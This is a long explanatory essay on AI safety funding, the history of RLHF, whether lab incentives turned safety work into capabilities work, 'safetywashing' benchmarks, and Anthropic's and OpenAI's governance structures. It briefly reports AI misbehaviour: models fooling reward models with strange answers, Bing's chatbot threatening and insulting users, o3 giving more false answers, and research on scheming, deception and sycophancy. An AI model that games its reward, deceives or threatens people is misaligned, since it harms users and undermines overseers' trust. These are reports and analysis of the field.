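AI alignment was itself once undone science. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". A committee of ordinary professors would probably have refused to fund it, but a few rich people with unusual beliefs paid for it. Many computer science departments now have more students who want to study it than they can supervise. A small group of wealthy funders is bad at covering every question, but it can be very good at starting fields that experts dismiss.

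In a close community, people who trust each other can also share results the same week. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in this field is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also has other problems, including reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews.

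Fast research has drawbacks. Researchers who study language have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in 2025 that research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who thought they had taught apes to use language. Those scientists were sincere, but they read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield works at the British government's AI Security Institute, so this criticism came from inside the field.

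New funders are arriving. Britain started its institute with £100 million, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own, and Australia promised A$29.9 million over four. In the dataset of 323 events, governments account for 44% of the grant money, nearly all of it since 2023. That figure slightly overstates their share, because it includes budgets they have announced but not yet spent and leaves out more than $100 million of Open Philanthropy's giving. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and society, though much of that will go to subjects such as education and the arts.

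Governments have their own reasons to prefer some research questions. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. But an official worried about cyberattacks and a philanthropist worried about extinction will reject different ideas, so a researcher has a better chance of getting funded if they can apply to both.

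Some people in AI safety think the field should grow much faster. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the people who built up MATS, argues that the field admires researchers too much and gives too little credit to people who start organisations. Applications to MATS from would-be researchers were rising 1.8-fold a year, but the number of people it placed in research was growing only 1.25-fold. At the slower rate, a field grows about sixfold in eight years. Its author hopes for growth of between tenfold and a hundredfold in that time, which would take 1.33-fold to 1.78-fold growth every year.

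A critic replied in the comments that growth attracts people who want the jobs but don't care much about the problem. He said half of recent MATS participants could barely explain why AI might threaten human survival. The essay's writer disagreed, pointing out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic wasn't persuaded, because more ambitious applicants would also lower the acceptance rate.

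The critic and the essay's writer did agree that more and more MATS mentors want people who can run machine learning experiments, and that fewer look for a grasp of the wider strategy. The critic thinks this is because well-paid industry jobs reward those skills. If so, a charity-funded programme is partly training people for the labs, whether or not its donors intended that. The essay's writer considers the change an improvement because the field needs people who can get experiments to work.

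### What Anthropic's staff could pay for

Donations from Anthropic's public offering may soon far exceed what these donors give. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Spread evenly over 20 years, this would be $5.6 billion a year, and 2% of that would match Coefficient's recent annual spending on AI. Many other employees also plan to give, though they can't sell most of their shares yet.

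Much of the money will probably go to other causes, such as malaria and animal welfare, and some may never arrive, because the founders could change their minds or the share price could fall. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* also quotes David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, as saying that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy.

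Critics expect the staff to favour charities that don't threaten Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient and Anthropic do have close personal links. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But a funder could also refuse because it thinks a pause is a bad idea or that PauseAI is ineffective.

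An individual employee's financial conflict of interest is small. Suppose she holds $40 million of Anthropic shares and gives $100,000 to a group like PauseAI. If her gift adds a one in 10,000 chance of a law that would halve the company's value, it costs her $2,000 on average (40 million × 0.5 ÷ 10,000). Someone willing to give away $100,000 is unlikely to care about another $2,000. Her colleagues' opinions and her own belief that the company does good probably matter more. Employees' views on this vary, and more than a thousand at frontier labs signed July's statement on pacing AI development.

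The people who receive the money face a much stronger incentive. A charity that gets 60% of its budget from Anthropic's staff could lose most of its jobs if it annoyed those donors. Its director might therefore drop a critical report without being asked, and the donors would never know.

Charities differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, or from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer asked in March 2026.

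Staff wealth could make the field more diverse if thousands of donors each backed something they understood. An engineer who has seen a safety test fail may know about a problem that no foundation has heard of. But busy people often hand their money to an adviser, and Coefficient now offers to manage gifts from anyone who gives more than $250,000 a year. If most of these donors accept, the field will have far more money but hardly any more independent opinions about how to spend it. Coefficient sees this danger and in October 2025 asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

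## Have company incentives changed what counts as safety research?

Donors and grant programmes decide which safety questions outside researchers can afford to study. Inside the labs, managers decide, and much of what they have funded as safety research has also improved their products. In *What Just Happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that this overlap is now so great that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, criticises his own conduct there as well as other people's.

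### Arguments that bend

For years the safety community's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Researchers therefore judged a project by its marginal effect, meaning how much it changed things compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so a researcher who likes a project can usually find a comparison that favours it.

Suppose a researcher wants to train a larger language model. She can say that safety researchers need a strong model to study, that a rival will soon train one anyway, or that gradual progress now will prevent a sudden jump later. Any of these may be true, but if the project also brings her money and prestige, she has little reason to check whether they are.

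Researchers can also justify their work by how it supports someone else's. One researcher works on the hard part of alignment, a colleague builds tools for her, and another trains bigger models to test the tools on. All three can call their work alignment research, even if only the bigger models are ever finished.

Ngo thinks the community failed to stop this because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people and gave Sam Altman and Dario Amodei the benefit of the doubt for too long. While writing the post, he discovered that he had once downvoted an essay criticising the community's closeness to AI companies. He thinks he did it because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

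A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described something similar in the comments. From 2018, DeepMind advised its researchers that if outsiders asked about extinction, they should dismiss the idea as science-fiction alarmism and steer the conversation towards health or climate. Changing this guidance took months of internal lobbying, with resistance coming from the middle layers of the company rather than the top. This is one person's recollection, but the writer also admitted to still feeling too well trained in caution to say more about relations with other labs.

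Ngo claims that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want, a pattern he calls "pessimization", shouldn't have great power. His main example is a technique that began as a safety project and became part of every major chatbot. He doesn't claim that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to do that calculation.

### Training on human ratings

It is easier to recognise a good backflip than to write a computer program that defines one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. A program learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised until that program scored it highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

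The researchers came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They said the work would extend AI training to tasks whose goals are hard to specify and help address the worry that AI systems pursue objectives that differ from ours. The method had both commercial and safety uses from the beginning, because both depend on getting a machine to do what people want.

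Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's best-known early use of it was InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often ignored what users asked it to do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

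1. The team collected good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, and the training pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The predicted chance that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B is

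P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point more, it is 73%. In the third step, the model tries to maximise

r − β log(p_new / p_old)

where *p_old* is how likely the model was to give that answer after the first step, and *p_new* is how likely it is now. The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from what it learned by imitation. Without it, the model tends to find strange answers that fool the reward model.

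### A small model that beat a large one

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3, though the contractors' wages were an additional cost. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

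Ngo cites the small model's victory as evidence that RLHF was far better than supervised training alone. He misread the result, because the 175-billion-parameter model it beat had received no supervised training. Comparisons between models of the same size are a fairer test:

| Opponent (all with 175 billion parameters) | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 85% |
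| GPT-3 with a few worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 with supervised training | 73% |

Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time, so RLHF gave a clear advantage over supervised training, but these figures don't show that it helped as much as making the model 100 times larger would.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, suspected that even this advantage was inflated because the people rating the model had also supplied the preferences it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for this by having a separate group of contractors rate the outputs, and that group liked InstructGPT about as much. That is reassuring, although both groups came from the same hiring firms.

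InstructGPT's safety record was mixed. When its answers should have come only from text the user supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, while GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. Compared with GPT-3, it produced about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful but more when asked to be toxic, and it was no less biased. The contractors who helped train it had put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm. The training mostly made the model better at following instructions, which was what customers wanted but only part of what alignment researchers wanted.

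ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a project that some of the people working on it considered safety work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was developing WebGPT to browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Another commenter, who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, recalled telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously weak.

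### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano led much of the early RLHF work before leaving OpenAI at the start of 2021. Two months after ChatGPT came out, he argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that the work had been worth doing.

Before 2017, most AI researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong if someone did. He knew that raters would reward answers that looked good but weren't. He thought people would take that problem seriously only once they had a working system that showed it.

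More ambitious methods need the same techniques. In debate, two AIs argue about a question and a human judges who won, which could help people supervise systems that know more than they do. A lab can't build this without first teaching an AI to learn from human judgments. Christiano added that a safety community that avoided anything useful would never learn how to make its ideas work in practice.

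Paul Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments on Christiano's essay that this was far too low. Habryka put the extra AI investment caused by ChatGPT at about $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of his estimate of total AI investment in 2023. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka said eight to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly into building general AI.

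Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that ordinary supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for threatening and insulting users, is some evidence against Christiano's view. Habryka thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess.

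Christiano also argued that even without ChatGPT, people would soon have noticed how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out 15 weeks later. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by about 15 weeks, and AI progress by less, since research was already advancing without the boom. That makes Habryka's upper figure look too high, but we can't conclude much about RLHF from this, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human ratings too.

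### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano expected that Schulman would have built something like ChatGPT without him. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have been persuaded not to. Ngo raises the same objection to the whole field. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI's safety team to DeepMind, where he led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human ratings. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. The people who would have done the work anyway were usually other safety researchers, and perhaps former colleagues.

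That weakens the excuse for the group, even if the excuse was reasonable for each person. If Christiano, Irving and Schulman had all refused, RLHF might have arrived much later. But capabilities researchers also want models that follow instructions, and they would surely have tried something similar once GPT-3 existed.

Christiano's other main argument concerns an *overhang*, a stock of unused chips or easy improvements that lets AI advance suddenly once somebody uses it. Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes capable enough to be worth studying closely but isn't yet dangerous. With the chips available then, it takes until 2030 to become dangerous, so safety researchers have two years to study it. If everyone holds back and AI reaches the same stage in 2030 instead, better chips might cut those two years to one. AI would then become dangerous in 2031, a year later than if nobody had held back, but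 researchers would have had only half as long to study nearly dangerous systems.

Whether holding back is wise in this example depends on how much more researchers can learn from advanced systems than from weak ones. The argument for speeding up also assumes that early progress doesn't cause companies to build chips faster, as ChatGPT did. Ngo adds that people used the argument to defend speeding up whatever they already wanted to work on, always assuming that some other shortage would slow AI down. He heard Altman say that rapid progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang of chips. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

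### Motive and effect

The history of RLHF is poor evidence that its inventors were fooling themselves. Christiano published the idea in 2015, before he joined OpenAI, and later left for a small non-profit that does theoretical research. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, joined the same non-profit. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo replied that people gain less from a lab after a few years there, so their leaving also fits his account. That may be true, but an account that fits both staying and leaving explains little about why anyone did either.

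Ngo also got one of his examples wrong. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. He withdrew the claim after one reader pointed out that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo also said he had moved a little towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet at the time, after learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs, had praised a follow-up paper for measuring how the method breaks down.

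The evidence about the effect of company incentives is much stronger. Christiano wanted human ratings to be a first step towards debate and similar methods. Human ratings made products that people would pay for, and all three leading labs adopted them. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising advanced AI, and neither got very far.

This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if a lab expanded the part of the safety agenda that helped its products and left the rest small. A company can shift a university field in much the same way by choosing whom to fund. The later steps may also have stalled for the innocent reason that they were hard. Christiano said he had expected debate to start working with models about a hundredth of the size it turned out to need.

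The best reply to Ngo came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. Marks accepts that alignment work has sped up AI, and thinks this is almost inevitable because misaligned products sell badly. He asks what the work achieved in return. Today's models could probably do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo thinks most of this was luck. Both arguments depend on how AI would have turned out without the safety researchers, which neither of them can show.

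### What the labs publish

Studies of published papers avoid some of these arguments about motive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 2020 to early 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on work done before a product's release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. The study found large gaps in research on AI in medicine and finance, and on persuasive or addictive features.

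This gap is odd because companies have the best data on how people use their products. A company might avoid the subject because a paper showing that its chatbot harms people would help anyone suing it. But the study counted publications, and companies may do this research without publishing it. Documents from the lawsuits against OpenAI could show which explanation is right.

Marks gives a rare account of why a safety team doesn't publish some of its work. He publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work is dull and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some of it would also make models more commercially valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues worried about helping competitors. A method that would make every lab's AI safer could therefore stay secret because it would also make the AI more valuable.

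Ngo criticizes a different kind of safety work, stopping chatbots from producing pornography or offensive opinions, which he calls "brand safety." He thinks it has turned "harmless" into a political standard, and notes that three of the six harms listed in one Anthropic paper were toxic language, social bias and extremist text. That judgment depends on politics as much as evidence, and many people with no financial stake in AI companies also object to racist chatbots. But he is right that a lab can greatly expand this work, and call it safety, without learning anything about whether a more powerful system would obey people.

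### Do safety tests measure safety?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, rise simply because models get better at everything. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score, then measured how closely safety scores tracked it across models. If the two rise together, a lab can report progress on safety just by training a bigger model.

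One of the study's authors wrote in reply to Ngo that about half the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general ability. These included tests of how well chatbots satisfy human raters, which RLHF trains them to do, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. Dan Hendrycks, the study's senior author, had helped create ETHICS, so the researchers were not only criticizing their rivals.

Small choices in how to measure a property can change which model scores better. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% sure, while model B answers 90% correctly and always says it is 100% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. A scores 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) and B scores 0.10 (0.1 × 1²). B scores better because it answers more questions correctly, even though A's confidence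 matches its accuracy and B's doesn't. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score closely tracked general ability, while a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy barely did.

The study shows that researchers should hesitate before crediting safety work for gains that larger models might have brought anyway. But a high correlation between a safety benchmark and general ability doesn't prove that ability alone raised the score, because the labs with the best models also tend to do the most safety training. Nor does it make the benchmark useless, since a model that knows more true things may be safer in some ways. The study recommends that every safety benchmark report this correlation.

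Since then, some failures have become more common as models have become more capable. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, was more accurate than its predecessor o1 on a set of questions about people, but it gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI explained in the model's safety report that o3 made more claims, so it got more right and more wrong. A lab that reported only accuracy would have shown the improvement and left out the increase in false answers.

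### Why measurable problems win

Suppose a researcher can spend each half-year either on a project with an 80% chance of improving a benchmark score or on a puzzle about why models deceive people, which she has a 10% chance of solving. After five years of puzzles, she would have a 65% chance of having solved at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which might be worth far more than the eight better scores she could expect from benchmark projects. But she would also have a 73% chance of reaching her third half-yearly review with nothing to show her manager, so she might choose the benchmark even if her manager never told her to.

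Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, distinguishes problems that are *legible* to company leaders and officials from those that are not. A chatbot that insults customers is a legible problem, but one whose values would get worse if it became much more powerful is not. Raemon, another commenter on Ngo's post, argued that companies are naturally motivated to solve legible problems, which chief executives and politicians eventually notice. Safety researchers who help the labs with these problems may therefore mostly speed the labs up.

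The best answer to Raemon is that a problem can be obvious enough for a lab to work on, but not obvious enough to make the world stop until somebody solves it. So extra help with a legible problem could still make a difference when labs are rushing. Raemon's argument is most convincing for ordinary product faults, where customers complain and the lab has time to respond.

Marks thinks measurement also protects researchers from fooling themselves. Many elegant explanations in interpretability have turned out to be illusory, and he thinks practical use is a good way to find out which ones are real. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes researchers who have followed this advice and now judge their tools by whether the tools improve a chosen measure. Others still want to understand the whole network, hoping for benefits they can't specify in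 advance. Ngo sides with them. He thinks researchers learn very little by asking only whether a method works, and he would like them to study whatever surprises them.

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI could draw safety research further towards measurable problems. In one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced these failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

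Judging which research is worth doing was much harder for the models. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, gave them 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. A model guessing at random would get 60%, or about 55 pairs, about 4% of the time. The chance that at least one of several models would do so is higher, so even the best model's result could be partly luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

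Experts also disagree about proposals, and nobody yet knows which ones will matter, so a low score on this test may partly reflect the experts' tastes. But together the studies suggest that agents can already make rapid progress once somebody has defined a failure and a way to score it, and that they are little help in deciding which failures to define. A lab that handed its safety research to agents now would get far more work on problems it can already measure, while the hardest questions might get no more attention than before.

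### Should a safety-minded researcher join a lab?

One argument for joining a lab is access. A lab's staff can study models that outsiders won't see for months, and learn the mundane details of how training works. If a safety method needs changes to the training process, somebody inside has to make them. One commenter argued more broadly that the people who build AI had better be worried about the risks. If everyone who was worried left, the most careful people would have no part in the decisions.

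The argument against working at an AI company is that the researcher may speed up AI and come to think like her employer. Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment in Prague, doubts that intelligence protects anyone from this, since a clever person finds better justifications. Ngo says he joined OpenAI largely for the money, prestige and closeness to power. He thinks that he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it, learned a lot there about dealing with people who mislead others. But he thinks most of OpenAI's alignment staff got worse at dealing with such people.

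How much a researcher changes a lab depends on who would otherwise do the job. If a capabilities post has hundreds of good applicants, someone almost as able would take it if she didn't, so she speeds the lab up only slightly by joining. If she takes a safety post that the lab would have left empty, all her work is work the lab would otherwise have gone without. Alignment work on products falls in between. Marks says a lab can often move other researchers onto this work, so by taking such a job she may free one of them to work on capabilities.

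Refusing to advance AI capabilities or join an AI company can make it harder for researchers to raise money, keep staff and gain influence. In early 2023 Kulveit's group thought of several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of them and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit said researchers get roughly "zero credit for steps not taken". People listen to Kokotajlo partly because he used to work at OpenAI. If he had been more cautious and never joined, he might be unknown.

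Another alignment researcher replied that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but would rather not die. Some people can resist the incentive, but Kulveit argues that a field can't rely on everyone doing so, and would do better to reward restraint with grants and jobs.

Marks has an obvious interest in defending his own choice, but his advice is cautious. He thinks speeding up one's favourite lab is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He recommends safety teams at the labs, but also METR, government institutes and independent research groups, and he thinks some lab safety researchers should leave for these outside organisations. He is sceptical of joining a lab to gain political influence inside it, because staff will have less influence once AI does more of the research. In his experience Anthropic's leaders respond to good arguments, though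 he adds that if they have tricked him, they could trick a new recruit too.

These considerations favour a safety post at a lab for someone who needs the lab's models for their research and could afford to leave. They count against taking a capabilities post in the hope of being a good influence, because the work speeds up AI immediately and the influence may never come. People who don't need secret models can do most of the same research at an outside group, with less pressure to agree.

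Marks advises anyone considering a lab job to discuss it with thoughtful people who don't work at one. Ngo suggests stating publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, then admitting it if they turn out to be wrong. Before her first shares vest, a new recruit could write down what the lab would have to do for her to resign, and give the list to a friend who doesn't work there or own shares in it. She might later change her mind for good reasons, but she would have to explain them to that friend.

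## Can legal structures or staff hold a company to its safety promises?

A company can write down in advance what would make it stop, but the promise is worth little if nobody can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to build enforcement into their legal structures. Some of their staff have tried to hold them to their promises through open letters, resignations and leaks to journalists.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

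Directors of an ordinary American company answer to its shareholders, who elect them and can sue them. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit, as stated in its prospectus, is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

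Being a public benefit corporation helps directors who want to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered his likely effect on public debate.

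The form does much less to restrain directors who want the money. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is about 16,000 Anthropic shares at early December's price, so many employees could probably bring a case. The victim of a cyberattack that used Claude could not bring one without owning enough shares.

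A shareholder who did sue would have to show that the directors were badly informed, had a conflict of interest, or made a decision that no sensible person would approve. Shareholders also have little reason to sue a company for putting profit ahead of safety, since they benefit from the profit.

A public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. Suppose delaying a new model by two months would cost $5 billion, and the model might cause an accident that would kill a million people and do $13 trillion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than about one in 2,600. A director who estimates the reduction at one in 1,000 should vote to delay, and one who estimates it at one in 10,000 should vote to release. Although accountants can check the $5 billion afterwards, nobody can check the probability, and a judge would probably accept either vote.

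Sarah Kreps, who heads Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". A company director who believes this will see no conflict between the public benefit and faster growth.

A company can also change the wording of its charter. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this phrase. The change probably made little practical difference, because almost any useful product could satisfy either version.

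### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained in 2023 that the company's legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust with the power to choose some of its directors. The trust has five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

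By the time Anthropic went public, it had five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share on ordinary matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (a single share) | The seven founders jointly | 50.1% of the total on ordinary matters | No |
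| T | The Trust | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their joint vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore outvote every other shareholder on ordinary matters.

The board has seven seats. The Trust fills three, and the founders' votes effectively fill another three. The Associated Press explains that the Trust only nominates the seventh director. A board committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) nevertheless counts the seat as the Trust's, which would give the Trust a majority.

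If the other six directors split evenly over whether to release a dangerous model, the director in the seventh seat would cast the deciding vote, and the founders could have vetoed that person. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee, according to a Reuters story in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but it exempts companies that someone else controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust has power over its board, and that power therefore helped a founder gain a say over the Trust's nominee.

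The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei or anyone else at Anthropic, as a company spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. A majority of the board could replace Amodei. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them first, and Gadinis doubts that the trustees could remove a majority.

NPR reports that the founders can also get rid of the Trust if all seven agree and a majority vote of shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". thezvi reads the prospectus the same way, and adds that employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

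The need for all seven founders to agree to abolish the Trust may protect it less than it seems to, because they are likely to agree or disagree as a group. They left OpenAI together and have run a company together for five years. Suppose each founder had an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all seven would agree is only 21% (0.8⁷) if they decide independently, but it could be much closer to 80% if their decisions are closely linked.

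AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out this weakness early, arguing that shareholders could apparently overrule the Trust and criticizing Anthropic for not publishing the details. The prospectus answers some of these complaints. But shortly before the offering, the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, reported that the documents governing the Trust were still unpublished.

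Anthropic kept its promise to let the Trust choose most of the board within four years, if the seventh seat counts. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust, says its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

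thezvi calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher among the first trustees, left in 2024. A drug company executive may still be a good choice, because drug companies often spend years on trials before they can sell anything. But he will depend on Anthropic's staff to tell him what a model can do.

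There seems to be no public case of the Trust forcing the founders to do something they opposed. Gadinis told NPR that the Trust and the founders were aligned when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, while the company felt it was ahead of its rivals. We would learn much more about the Trust from a disagreement when Anthropic was behind.

### A pledge the founders can take back

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. The prospectus describes this pledge as voluntary and revocable, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which relays a Fortune report. The founders haven't decided when they will donate or to whom. Each could give away 98% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering and still have a say over the founders' joint vote.

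If a founder has $20 billion of shares and a safety delay would cut the price by 10%, the delay would reduce the founder's holding by $2 billion. If the founder has sincerely pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, only $400 million of that money would have gone to personal spending, and the other $1.6 billion would have gone to charity. This weakens greed as a motive for rushing, but generous founders can still have a strong reason to want the share price to rise, because someone who had planned to spend the $1.6 billion on preventing malaria might mind losing it more than losing money for luxuries.

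Anthropic has separately committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which it will own outright. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that, unlike a foundation, such a fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Outsiders will have to rely on the company's own reports to learn where the money goes.

### How OpenAI gave up its cap

OpenAI began with a stricter arrangement. When the non-profit set up its capped-profit company in 2019, the first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors.

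That board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes pressure to reinstate him from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but if they had refused to take him back, they might have been left controlling a company with almost no staff.

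The staff's revolt is weak evidence of how they would react to a decision that was clearly about safety. The board said only that Altman hadn't been consistently candid with it, and gave no example. Employees might have behaved differently if the board had shown them a dangerous test result. But they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

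In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The restructuring it completed that October removed the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation and owns 26% of it.

Whether the Foundation gained or lost money depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors take the first $1 trillion and left the rest to the non-profit. A 26% share is then worth more if OpenAI produces less than about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but gets $2.6 trillion now. The non-profit therefore loses most if AI makes OpenAI extremely rich, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

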